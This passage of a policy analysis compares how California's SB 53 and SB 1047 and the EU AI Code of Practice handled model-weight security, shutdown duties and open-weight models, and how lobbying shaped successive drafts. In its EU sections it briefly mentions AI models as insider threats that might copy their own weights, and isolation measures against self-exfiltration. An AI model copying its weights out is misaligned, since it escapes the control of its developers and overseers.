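| Review | After material changes | Also once a year |

LegiScan records further amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The changes to the level of detail probably came on 5 September, because Wiener told the privacy committee six days later that recent amendments had "streamlined and simplified" the disclosures. In July the committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, and by 5 September the threshold had risen to $500 million. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue therefore does not have to describe how it protects its model weights, although its model may be as useful to a thief as a larger company's.

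Narrowing which security practices developers must describe could matter as much as requiring less detail. The July version would have required developers to describe their cybersecurity as a whole, including how they protect source code and research know-how. The signed clause covers only model weights, although a rival who learns how a company trains its models may not need the weights. In the letters that legislative staff quoted, no one asks specifically for this cut.

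The lower level of detail is easier to trace to industry lobbying. The committee's September analysis says that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and lists simpler disclosure requirements among the changes. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet thanked Wiener in a joint letter for changing how much detail frameworks required. They also wanted companies to be free to withhold sensitive information without justifying each redaction, but legislators did not adopt that request. The final version added the words "comply with", so the state can hold developers to what they say about their security, although they can now say less.

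### The working group's report

The governor's working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025, three weeks before the clause appeared. The report recommended carefully tailored policies to improve transparency in areas where the public knows too little, including "safety and security practices", but did not argue for or against any bill. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) names cybersecurity practices as one of the key areas for transparency requirements.

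In a letter printed in the California Senate floor analysis, the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, and allied groups wrote that the framework's cybersecurity element directly mirrored the report. That claim fits the July version better than the signed one. The July version required a developer to describe its cybersecurity practices in general, as the working group had recommended, and added a requirement on model weights. The September amendments removed the general requirement and kept the one on weights.

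Bommasani and colleagues also thought that transparency was not enough by itself. They described how tobacco companies had concealed what their own research showed about smoking, and concluded that someone independent has to check an industry's claims. They also wanted incentives for AI developers to set out safety practices and follow them. The words "comply with" in the bill serve that aim, but legislators removed its requirement for independent audits in the final amendments.

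Industry's effect on the recommendation, and on the report's treatment of cybersecurity, is unclear. The published list names 24 reviewers of the 18 March 2025 draft, including academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan and policy researchers such as Helen Toner. None is listed with an AI company affiliation. The working group's leaders then sought feedback from a wider range of sectors through a form, but the list does not show which companies responded or whether any of them wrote about security.

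### Who supported and opposed the bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments. According to KQED (2025), it was the first large AI company to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had feared SB 1047's "precise tests" would be too rigid and quickly become outdated. In its letter to legislators, which does not mention model weights, Anthropic praised the new bill for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Neither criticism fits SB 1047's cybersecurity clause very well, because that clause prescribed no tests or particular measures.

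The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill at the July hearing and again in September. In July, CalChamber and a coalition of trade groups opposed it unless amended. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet still held that position on 11 September, and the Insights Association had joined them. BSA, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation opposed the bill outright. Committee staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider after the late amendments.

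The extracts of opponents' letters that legislative staff printed contain no objection to the weight-security clause. Only the Secure AI Project's letter mentions the framework's cybersecurity element, which it supports. Opponents mostly raised security as a reason to disclose less. Chamber of Progress argued that even describing a redaction could expose vulnerabilities, and that malicious actors could exploit what companies published about weaknesses in their models. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the risk summaries that companies must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

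The bill already dealt with most of these concerns, which are reasonable in principle. Companies can redact anything necessary to protect their cybersecurity, and they have to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for it allows. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The three associations also quoted the working group's advice to be careful about publishing concrete vulnerabilities, but a company can describe in general terms how it guards its weights without revealing any.

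The associations' objection to the revenue threshold is stronger. They argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The working group had also cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size. The point is a good one for weight security, because small developers can least afford strong defences and their customers may never ask about them. Legislators partly adopted the request by requiring a basic transparency report from smaller frontier developers, but that report does not cover security, and they kept the revenue threshold for the weights clause.

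Chamber of Progress also wrote that the framework's predecessor, the safety and security protocol, required an impractical amount of planning for speculative scenarios. In the same letter, the group criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs that is not in the signed law, so the letter was at least partly out of date when the Senate printed it. The later simplification is consistent with the group's complaint about excessive detail, but several other groups made the same complaint.

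Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the investor Andreessen Horowitz are not on the committee's September list of supporters and opponents. At the hearing that day, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and he replied that he could not speak for them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The companies may still have been involved in the process. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democrats.

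OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz made broad arguments against state regulation. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, an article based on an interview with the senator, mentions a letter from OpenAI asking Newsom to let AI companies comply only with federal standards, and a blog post in which Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might be unconstitutional. As reported, neither argument concerned the security of model weights. Google, Meta and Microsoft come up in the debate mainly because supporters cited their existing practices. Encode AI said the bill codified voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic told legislators that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had frameworks similar to its own.

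Some evidence suggests that companies helped to shape the September amendments. Politico, in a report that KQED linked to, said they were made with apparent input from OpenAI and others. Adam Billen of Encode told the committee that the final round resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, and Wiener confirmed that he had worked intensively with both. After the signing, KQED published *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. None of these accounts connects a particular company to a particular clause. Some of the changes may have come from the governor's office, which had its own interest in a bill that Newsom could sign.

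### The framework duty and Anthropic's 2024 requests

SB 53 follows Anthropic's 2024 proposals for SB 1047 more closely than SB 1047 did. The table compares the requests that affect security or its enforcement. The last column uses the usual labels to show whether SB 53 matches each request. Because Anthropic made these requests about SB 1047, a match doesn't show that the request influenced SB 53.

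| Anthropic's 2024 request | SB 53 as signed | Outcome in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The state should not prescribe a company's plan | Lists topics but sets no standard | Adopted |
| Before harm, act only on missing or broken plans, false statements or imminent risk | Penalties for missing documents, broken frameworks, false statements and unreported incidents | Adopted |
| After a catastrophe, judge a company partly by the quality of its plan | No such rule | Not adopted |
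| Publish a redacted plan and keep the full text for five years | Required | Adopted |
| Drop customer checks at computing clusters | Absent | Adopted |
| Drop contractors from the whistleblower rules | Dropped in September 2025 | Adopted |
| Abolish the new supervisory body | No new regulator | Adopted |

SB 53 also gives the state less power than Anthropic was prepared to accept in 2024, because it has no equivalent of the company's proposed rules on imminent risk and on liability after a catastrophe. If a thief used stolen weights to cause mass casualties, the state could penalize the developer under SB 53 for breaking its own security commitments but not for having made weak ones. Victims could still sue under California's general negligence law, but SB 53 does not direct courts to consider the quality of the developer's plan.

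Anthropic's influence is better documented for 2024. Wiener said then that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*. For SB 53, he and the sponsors credited the working group. Publishing company plans was also an established practice by 2025, when the legislature found that the major developers already produced such frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic's proposal may have reached SB 53 through Wiener's experience with SB 1047, but nobody involved has said so in the documents legislators published.

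Several of SB 1047's other requirements also disappeared, some of which bore on theft and tampering:

- **Shutdown.** Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down. In July 2025 the privacy committee proposed that they should at least disclose whether they had this ability, but the signed law lacks even that.
- **Customer checks.** Operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model.
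- **Limits on release.** Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- **State oversight.** A Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards.

Dropping the customer checks weakened protection against stolen weights only a little. The checks would have applied to customers who wanted to train a covered model, not to a thief who merely ran a stolen one. If a thief retrained the model to remove its safeguards, the checks would have applied only if the retraining was extensive enough to produce a new covered model. They could have exposed a well-funded group building on a stolen model, but that group might have used its own computers or rented them outside the United States.

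## The EU Code's security commitments from first draft to final text

In November 2024, the first draft of the EU Code had each company describe security protections it had chosen itself, which is roughly what SB 53's final clause does. A month later, the independent experts drafting the Code named the attackers that companies signing it had to withstand and the RAND security level they had to reach. The experts tightened this requirement in March 2025. In July they dropped the RAND level and let each company set its own security goal, but they kept a detailed list of protections that a company must either adopt or replace with something that does the same job.

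The working group on technical risk mitigation, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was responsible for the commitment. Some people were involved in both the Californian and European efforts. Bengio reviewed a draft of the California working group's report in 2025, and Rishi Bommasani, the report's first-named author, was a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
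|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Insiders only | Well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders; states if the company expects them | Well-resourced non-state actors, including human or AI insiders | Chosen by the company, but must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any others it expects |
| Benchmark | None | RAND's SL3; SL4 or above encouraged against states | At least SL3 "or equivalent", and higher goals as the detailed measures specify | None; RAND's report is an example of guidance |
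| What to protect | Weights and related assets | Weights and associated assets, such as algorithmic insights | Weights, algorithmic insights, training data and training code | Models and their physical infrastructure |
| Protections | Four kinds, all optional | 26, all required | In a separate document | 25 objectives, each with listed protections |
| Substitutes | Company chooses freely | Additions only | Another benchmark, if equivalent | Allowed if they achieve the same objective |

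### An optional list, November 2024

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), security was one part of a single measure on reducing risk. Signatories would describe their protections in a safety and security framework, a company document much like SB 53's frontier AI framework. The protections had to be proportionate to the risk and cover unreleased weights and any other unreleased assets or information needed to train or use the model. The draft said these protections "could entail" guarding weights in storage, in transit and in use, controlling and monitoring access, hiring testers and accredited reviewers to probe the defences, and screening for insider threats, but it made none of these steps compulsory.

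The draft still asked for more than SB 53 later did. Companies had to design their protections to keep systemic risk below an intolerable level, acknowledge where adequate protections did not yet exist, and report how well their security had performed in their assessments. But a company whose protections fell short could continue developing or release a model under conditions set in its own framework, and the drafters suggested a cost-benefit analysis as one such condition. The second draft does not mention that option.

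The Code also covers the unpublished weights of commercial models, whereas SB 53 leaves open whether "unreleased" weights include them. The first draft required a company that offered a model only through its own service to protect the weights during and after the launch. Under the final text, the duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The rest was unsettled. The drafters asked participants which cybersecurity standards should apply at each level of risk, and how standards for AI models should differ from those in other fields. Participants had until 28 November to reply.

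### SL3 and 26 protections, December 2024

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline, and now gave security its own commitment. A company would have to stop attempts to steal model weights by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, in line with RAND's SL3 benchmark. If the company expected a state to try, the draft encouraged SL4 or higher but did not require it. SB 1047 would have required developers to take account of advanced persistent threats, a term broad enough to cover state groups. The European draft therefore demanded less protection against states, but it was much more specific about what a company had to do.

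Beside the new commitment, the drafters explained that commenters had wanted more concrete mitigations. They wrote that they believed SL3 was appropriate and expected feedback on it. They did not identify the commenters. Companies that wanted to know in advance whether they complied had as much reason to ask for concrete rules as campaigners who wanted strict ones, so it is unclear from the explanation which side prompted the change. Requiring SL3 also went against RAND's advice not to use its levels for compliance.

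Below the benchmark came 26 protections in five groups. Some were ordinary office security, such as password policies, email filters and regular software updates. The ones for weights were much more demanding. A company would have to:

- keep a registry of every device and location that stored the weights
- raise an alert whenever anyone copied them to a device outside its control
- encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip
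- store them only on machines that hosted nothing less sensitive
- harden the software that could reach them, for instance by limiting how fast it could send out data.

Only confidential computing came with a condition. Companies had to adopt it "once available and practical", which fits the view of RAND's experts that it was not yet ready for production.

Companies could add to this minimum list of protections, but the draft gave them no right to replace one with another. The drafters also proposed performance indicators, with a target that 100% of copies of the weights have all the protections. They wanted companies to follow published standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls.

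The same draft took the opposite approach to safety mitigations, such as filtering a model's outputs or training it to refuse dangerous requests. The drafters only encouraged companies to consider a list of mitigations, explaining that a fixed set might become outdated or even counterproductive. They thought an outcome-based approach would probably work best in a field with few established solutions. They did not explain why they treated security differently, but the most likely reason is that security engineers do have established solutions.

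### A position paper in the German lobby register

The second draft drew 336 written submissions, 18 fewer than the first. One industry response is public because someone filed it in the German parliament's lobby register, where lobbyists publish papers they have sent to federal politicians and officials. The paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, does not carry the name of a company or association. The concerns it raises about trade secrets and "highly regulated global customers" suggest a firm that sells models to large businesses, or an association of such firms, but that description fits many of the companies the Code was written for.

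Most of the paper's two pages deal with documentation, copyright, outside evaluation of models, and the boundary between a model and the products built on it. Security takes up a single point. The filer called the draft's requirements for security, including those for stored weights, overly prescriptive. The general objection to the systemic-risk commitments was that many of them would lock in practices that are changing quickly, or duplicate one another and so divert resources from safety. For security the filer made three requests:

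1. Replace the prescriptive requirements with measures based on risk and outcomes.
2. Reflect differences in risk between the assets that the measures cover.
3. Defer to technical standards, where feasible, for the details of implementation.

The third request was to change the role of standards in the Code. The second draft already cited many standards, including four of the filer's eight examples: ISO 27001, NIST SP 800-53, NIST SP 800-171 and INCITS 359-2004. It required companies to carry out the listed protections and also follow the standards. The filer proposed that the Code state an aim and leave the detail to a standard.

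That would have affected weight security in practice. ISO 27001 requires an organisation to assess its own risks and select suitable controls, but contains nothing specific to model weights. If its risk assessment treated the weights like any other research file, a certified company could have excellent general security and still let dozens of researchers copy them to their own machines. The paper does not address the drafters' November question about how standards for AI should differ from those in other fields.

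The paper does not mention SL3 and contains no complaint about the attackers that the drafters had named. The filer may have regarded a RAND level as one of the prescriptive requirements, but did not ask the drafters to remove it.

The paper also uses security to argue for giving outsiders less access. The second draft would have let external evaluators ask for "non-restrictive" access to models, and the filer objected that companies normally open their models only to selected assessors, under security and confidentiality restrictions. This concern is reasonable, since every outside team with deep access adds a route to the weights. The final text partly addresses it. Companies must still give evaluators adequate access, but they have to consider the risk to the model's security, and the evaluators need suitable information security.

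### A higher minimum, March 2025

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 11 March 2025, kept SL3 and put "at least" in front of it, although some companies had hoped for a lower security level. Signatories would also commit to meeting higher goals such as SL4 or SL5, with detailed measures set out in a separate document. The December draft had only encouraged this.

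They also expanded insider threats to include AI systems as well as people, which covers a model that tries to copy its own weights. The "associated assets" that companies had to guard along with the weights now explicitly included training data and training code. This moved away from the filer's second request, because the commitment set the same goal for the weights and a broader set of other assets.

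Two changes gave companies more room. Companies could meet RAND's SL3 "or equivalent", which let them use a comparable scale. The drafters also dropped the performance indicators, said the final Code would not contain any, and tightened the reporting commitments in their place.

The December draft required companies to work in line with the SL3 "benchmark", while the March draft required them to meet the SL3 "security goal". RAND's benchmarks are sets of recommended protections, whereas its levels are defined by the attacker that the protections should stop. A company held to a goal therefore has more freedom to choose its methods. This small change in wording fits the filer's request for measures based on outcomes, but the drafters had their own reasons to make it.

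METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework*, written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and based mainly on the third draft, gives an idea of how that draft would have worked. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cautioned that the sample was not its ideal framework and that nobody had checked it for legal compliance. The imaginary company promises to reach SL3 before it develops a model that could carry out cyberattacks of the kind states conduct, or one that could guide non-experts towards chemical or biological weapons. It promises to reach at least SL4 before it develops a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, partly because a state might steal such a model and use it to speed up its own AI research.

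METR notes that nobody has yet developed security measures at SL4 and above, although RAND has outlined them. A company that adopted this sample would therefore promise not to build its most powerful models until someone developed the security to protect them. SB 1047's first version had put developers in a similar position. Such a commitment is a strong reason for a company to refuse to sign a voluntary code.

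### A goal that each company sets, July 2025

The final text no longer sets a required security level. Instead, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) asks each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, and the goal must take account of its models' current and likely future capabilities. The protections must make the systemic risk from theft, unauthorised access or unauthorised release acceptable.

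The final text is in one respect stricter on attacks by states than the second draft. The second draft only encouraged a company that expected such an attack to do more, while the final text requires it to name states in its security goal and meet that goal. The weakness is that the company decides whether it expects such an attack. A company whose model finds unknown flaws in widely used software could reasonably be asked to explain why no intelligence service would want the model, but a company with a less capable model could probably leave states out.

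The protections survived the change better than the benchmark did. An appendix to the chapter lists 25 objectives, each with one or more measures for achieving it. One objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights in storage and in transit, and the measure is encryption of at least 256 bits with the keys on a secure chip. A company that departs from a listed measure, perhaps because its computers are set up differently, must use an alternative that achieves the same objective. For example, a company that cannot use that kind of chip in a data centre where it rents space could keep the keys in another tamper-resistant device, but would have to justify the choice in its model report to the AI Office. Companies may also introduce the protections in stages as their models become more capable.

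Comparing the appendix with the December list shows that the drafters made some protections softer, some firmer and added several new ones.

| Protection | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored weights | Always | Always, "as appropriate" |
| Confidential computing | Once available and practical | "As appropriate" |
| Separate machines for sensitive data | Required | Absent |
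| Review of software that can reach the weights | By a security team | By a security team or automated tools, or both |
| Check on who may access the weights | Regularly | At least every six months |
| Office networks | Protection of wireless networks | Also multi-factor login and separate guest networks |
| Models that copy themselves out | Absent | Models run in isolated environments |
| Tampering with training | Absent | Checks of training data |
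| Tests of staff integrity | Absent | Periodic |

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs five times in the final list of protections and never in the December list. It also qualifies outside security reviews, bug bounties and attacks staged by testers. Each use lets a company argue that a protection is unnecessary in its case. However, the final list adds checks of training data, so it covers tampering as well as theft.

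A general rule in the chapter's introduction limits how far a company can fall back on weaker measures. Samwald and colleagues write that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This is the main difference between the Code and SB 53. SB 53 lets a company choose which defences to describe, whereas the Code requires defences against phishing, malware and rogue employees, and the company must persuade the AI Office that its security goal is adequate. The AI Office also sees more than the Californian public, because companies must send it their frameworks and model reports without the redactions SB 53 allows, except where national security law requires them.

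The Code lost a common measure of security when the drafters removed SL3. Two companies with similar models can now set different security goals and both meet them. The model report must explain how far a company's protections align with international standards or other guidance. The drafters give RAND's report as an example of such guidance, so a company may still describe its protections in terms of security levels, but it can also choose another scale. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares the Code's security commitment with companies' practices, records that Anthropic deployed its model Sonnet 4.5 under "ASL-3", a tier from the company's own policy. Officials who want to compare Anthropic with a competitor must first work out how the two companies' scales relate.

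### How far the final text followed the paper

The final text goes a long way towards the three requests in the German filing.

| Request | Third draft's commitment | Final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures based on outcomes | "Or equivalent" added to SL3; indicators dropped | Each measure serves an objective, and companies can replace it | Adopted |
| Reflect differences in risk between assets | Same goal for weights and a longer list of other assets | Other assets no longer named; protections can follow a model's capabilities | Partly adopted |
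| Leave details to technical standards | RAND's level remains | Companies report how they align with standards, but the Code keeps its own detailed list | Partly adopted |

The filer's first request was for measures more oriented towards outcomes. The detailed list is still there, but it meets that request because a company may replace any measure on it with an equally effective one.

The filer's second request, for distinctions between assets, is harder to assess. The drafters instead removed algorithmic insights, training data and training code from the wording of the commitment. A company's general defences still protect these assets to some extent by keeping intruders out of its network, but the special protections now apply only to weights. Two months later, legislators narrowed SB 53 in much the same way.

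The third request produced almost the opposite of what the filer wanted. The final list of protections omits the four standards that appear in both the second draft and the paper. According to the introduction, a signatory may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that they cover the chapter's provisions, but the Code's own list remains the starting point.

None of this shows that the paper influenced the drafters. They had already argued for outcome-based rules in the second draft's section on safety mitigations. That draft also included a principle that companies should get credit for alternative methods that work at least as well with less burden. The simplest account of the final text is that the drafters extended this reasoning from safety to security. The second draft alone drew 336 submissions, so other companies may well have urged them to do so.

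Some requests went in the other direction. HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find and report security flaws), asked the drafters to include bug bounties, attacks staged by testers, and ways for outsiders to disclose flaws. It sells services of this kind. HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* claims that many of its recommendations are in the final text. All three of these are, so they count as adopted, but staged attacks were already in the first draft. The second draft added the other two, which stayed in, although the words "as appropriate" were later added to the bug bounty provision.

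### Rules that age and promises that vary

The strongest argument for flexibility is that a fixed list of security measures becomes outdated. Once attackers learn to defeat a listed protection, every company that relies on it is exposed, and companies required to maintain an obsolete measure spend money that could have bought a better one. The problem is worse because the Code is voluntary. The AI Office can encourage updates, but as the drafters noted in March 2025, signatories would still have to sign them, so a company could remain on an old list while others moved to a new one.

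This argument is stronger for some protections than for others. Confidential computing and defences against models that copy themselves are young techniques, and today's preferred versions may look naive in a few years. A registry of where the weights are, multi-factor login and prompt software updates have long been good practice, and it is hard to imagine a change in technology that would make them harmful. The December list contained far more of these established practices than of the newer techniques.

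The argument also does not explain why SL3 had to be removed. A level defined by the attacker a company must stop does not go out of date the way a list of measures does. If criminal groups improve, a company that has promised to stop them must improve too, and it can choose how. Read as a goal, SL3 is therefore an outcome-based requirement of the kind the filer wanted. The drafters removed it and kept the list, but allowed companies to substitute other measures. A better reason against SL3, apart from RAND's own caution, is that an auditor cannot easily test whether a company would withstand an attack that has not happened.

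Supporters of firm requirements reply that companies left to themselves promise very different things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) supports part of this claim. It finds that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final decision. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let them all lower their standards together. The study deals with safety frameworks as a whole, so it does not establish that security practice in particular is weak, and a company with vague documents may still have excellent defences.

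Still, a regulator has to work with these vague documents, and the same criticism applies to the Code's own wording. "As appropriate" is just as hard to enforce in a list of protections as in a company's framework. The final text reduces the problem by making companies justify each substitute and describe how their protections meet their goal, but the AI Office still has to judge these explanations one company at a time. A fixed security level would have moved some of that work to the drafting stage, but at SL4 and above it would have set requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

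### Signatures and enforcement

When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Neither complaint was specific to security. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the security commitment by signing the safety and security chapter, but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. This suggests that by the summer of 2025 weight protection was not among the parts of the Code that developers found hardest to accept.

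Signing the Code has mattered less since August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists formal requests for information among these powers.

The AI Office should already have much of the security information it would ask a signatory for. Signatories must give it their full framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith. The report must cover the security goal, all the protections and the reasons for any substitutes. Signatories must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Meta made none of these commitments, although the AI Act still requires it to secure any model with systemic risk that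 it offers in the EU. With non-signatories, the Commission has to rely more on its power to request information.

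## Rules for models whose weights are public

Meta, which refused to sign the Code, had already published the weights of a model that users downloaded more than a million times, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. A company that publishes a model's weights lets anyone copy them, so it cannot keep outsiders from getting them or shut down copies running on other people's computers. A security law that ignored this would in effect forbid open-weight models above its threshold. All three texts therefore limit the duties they impose on developers of such models, but the limits differ.

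### The full-shutdown duty

SB 1047 required developers to secure covered models and, before training began, to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of them. The definition of "full shutdown" determined how many copies a developer had to be able to stop, and legislators rewrote it at least three times.

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | The model, all copies and all derivatives on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" |
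| 5 June | The same, but only on computers of the original developer or a computing cluster's operator; copies under standard licences exempt |
| 20 June or 3 July | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| 19 August | Training, and only those covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |

The February bill defined a person as any individual, company or group acting together. Its literal wording required a developer to be able to stop the model on every computer in the world, unless the developer could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in the model. The drafters probably meant something narrower, since in June they replaced "a person" with the original developer and the operators of computing clusters.

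The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, objected to the early wording of the shutdown provision. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the coalition pointed out that a developer loses control of an open model once someone downloads it. It wanted legislators to explain how a shutdown could work for such models before they passed the provision. It conceded that the problem lay in the future, since nobody had yet openly released a model trained with 10^26 operations.

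The 5 June version, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), largely settled the matter by exempting any model obtained under a licence that the developer neither granted case by case nor negotiated separately. Open-weight models normally come with such a licence, which anyone can accept. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presents the exemption as a response to supporters of open models, who feared that only closed models could meet the duty. In Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, Wiener later described changes he had made "to accommodate the unique needs of the open-source community". The AI Alliance's request therefore counts as adopted, and the influence of open-source advocates as a group is well documented, although neither account credits a particular company.

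The exemption lasted a few weeks. When legislators next rewrote the definition, they dropped the words about licences and put "controlled by a developer" after "derivatives" but not after "covered model". IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, summarised this version.

By then the investor Andreessen Horowitz, which backs open-source AI developers, was campaigning against the bill. In late June it published an open letter saying the bill would "stifle open-source AI", according to Fortune (2024). Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He rejected the claim that the "kill switch" requirement could amount to a ban on open-source development, writing that it had never covered models outside the developer's control and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". He added that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen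 Horowitz had yet sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that Wiener had misdescribed his own bill, because the duty applied to all covered models "whether in the control of the developer or not". The firm was right about the wording, but the practical effect is less certain. The bill classed even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a downloaded copy would have been a derivative outside the developer's control. On that basis, a court could have accepted Wiener's reading that the duty covered only models the developer controlled. Still, a developer facing large penalties had good reason to want the bill to state that limit explicitly.

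Legislators added the missing words seventeen days later, so this request also counts as adopted. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, credits conversations with industry, academic and open-source stakeholders in general. Andreessen Horowitz's letter plausibly contributed, given its timing and the precision of its complaint, but Wiener had claimed all along to intend this limit.

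Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the duty on security grounds, comparing kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which criminals can exploit as easily as regulators can. The comparison holds for a switch built into the weights, which is the only kind that could shut down a downloaded copy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop the servers instead. An intruder could abuse that ability too, for instance to interrupt a service that hospitals use, but any company that operates an online service already faces this risk.

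The August wording excluded more than open-weight copies. Under the June exemption, a copy licensed to one large customer after negotiation could still fall within the duty if it ran on a computing cluster. Under the final definition, the duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. That also excluded stolen copies, which the February wording had literally covered, though a developer could have complied only by building a switch into the weights.

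### Responsibility for modified copies

People who download a model often retrain it, so legislators also had to decide when the original developer stopped being responsible for the result. The February bill set no such point. It treated any model adapted from another as a derivative, however extensive the changes, and required the original developer's safety protocol to guard against enabling dangerous derivatives. Brookings lists this among the bill's genuine flaws, noting that under the May version one developer could alter another's model indefinitely without taking on the liability.

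On 5 June legislators decided that an adapted model would no longer count as a derivative if the adaptation had used more than 25% of the computing power that went into the original. By August they had replaced the percentage with a fixed amount of 3 × 10^25 operations, together with a cost of more than $10 million, the figure Anthropic had proposed in July. The two computing limits are similar for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 10^27, the percentage would have required 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than eight times the fixed amount. For the largest models, the fixed amount therefore transferred the duty to secure the new model to the company that did the retraining after much less retraining.

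The final definition also appears to contain a drafting error. It counts a retrained copy as a derivative if the retraining used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, someone who spent a few thousand dollars removing a model's safeguards would have produced neither a derivative nor a new covered model. This would have mattered less than it seems to, because developers still had to test how others might modify the covered model itself.

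Even after these changes, SB 1047 did not exempt open-weight models. It barred developers from making a covered model available to the public if the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This test was hard for companies that publish weights to meet, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. That helps explain why supporters of open models still opposed the bill in August, when the shutdown problem was nearly solved.

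On 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill would make the original developer liable for misuse by others, and predicted that developers would stop releasing open-source models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Four days later, Wiener (2024) disputed several of her claims in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. At about the same time, Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company remained concerned about the bill's effect on innovation, "particularly on open source innovation". *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the bill an attack on open source.

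Mozilla (2024), Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the research group EleutherAI wrote to Wiener on 8 August. They argued that the bill would harm researchers, academics and small businesses that depend on open models. They compared a model's developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, since a word processor does not help its user plan a biological weapon. But it shows why developers of open models disliked having to give assurances about how strangers would use their models.

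The letter did not ask for any change to the shutdown duty or the cybersecurity clause. Three of its requests concerned definitions and tests:

| Request by Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI | Bill as passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Define "reasonable assurance" more closely | Protocol refers to "reasonable care" instead | Partly adopted |
| Reconsider the duty to name tests that would be sufficient to assure safety | Protocol must identify a testing procedure that takes reasonable care | Partly adopted |
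| Broaden the definition of an open-source model | No such definition among the bill's main terms | Not adopted |

Anthropic had also wanted looser rules on testing, so the first two outcomes do not show that this letter caused the changes.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom on 22 August, three days after the last change to the shutdown definition. It urged a veto and warned that developers would find the requirements "perhaps impossible to comply with given the dynamic nature of open-source AI". It did not specify which requirements it meant, and the most obviously impossible one had just been removed.

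### Unreleased weights in SB 53

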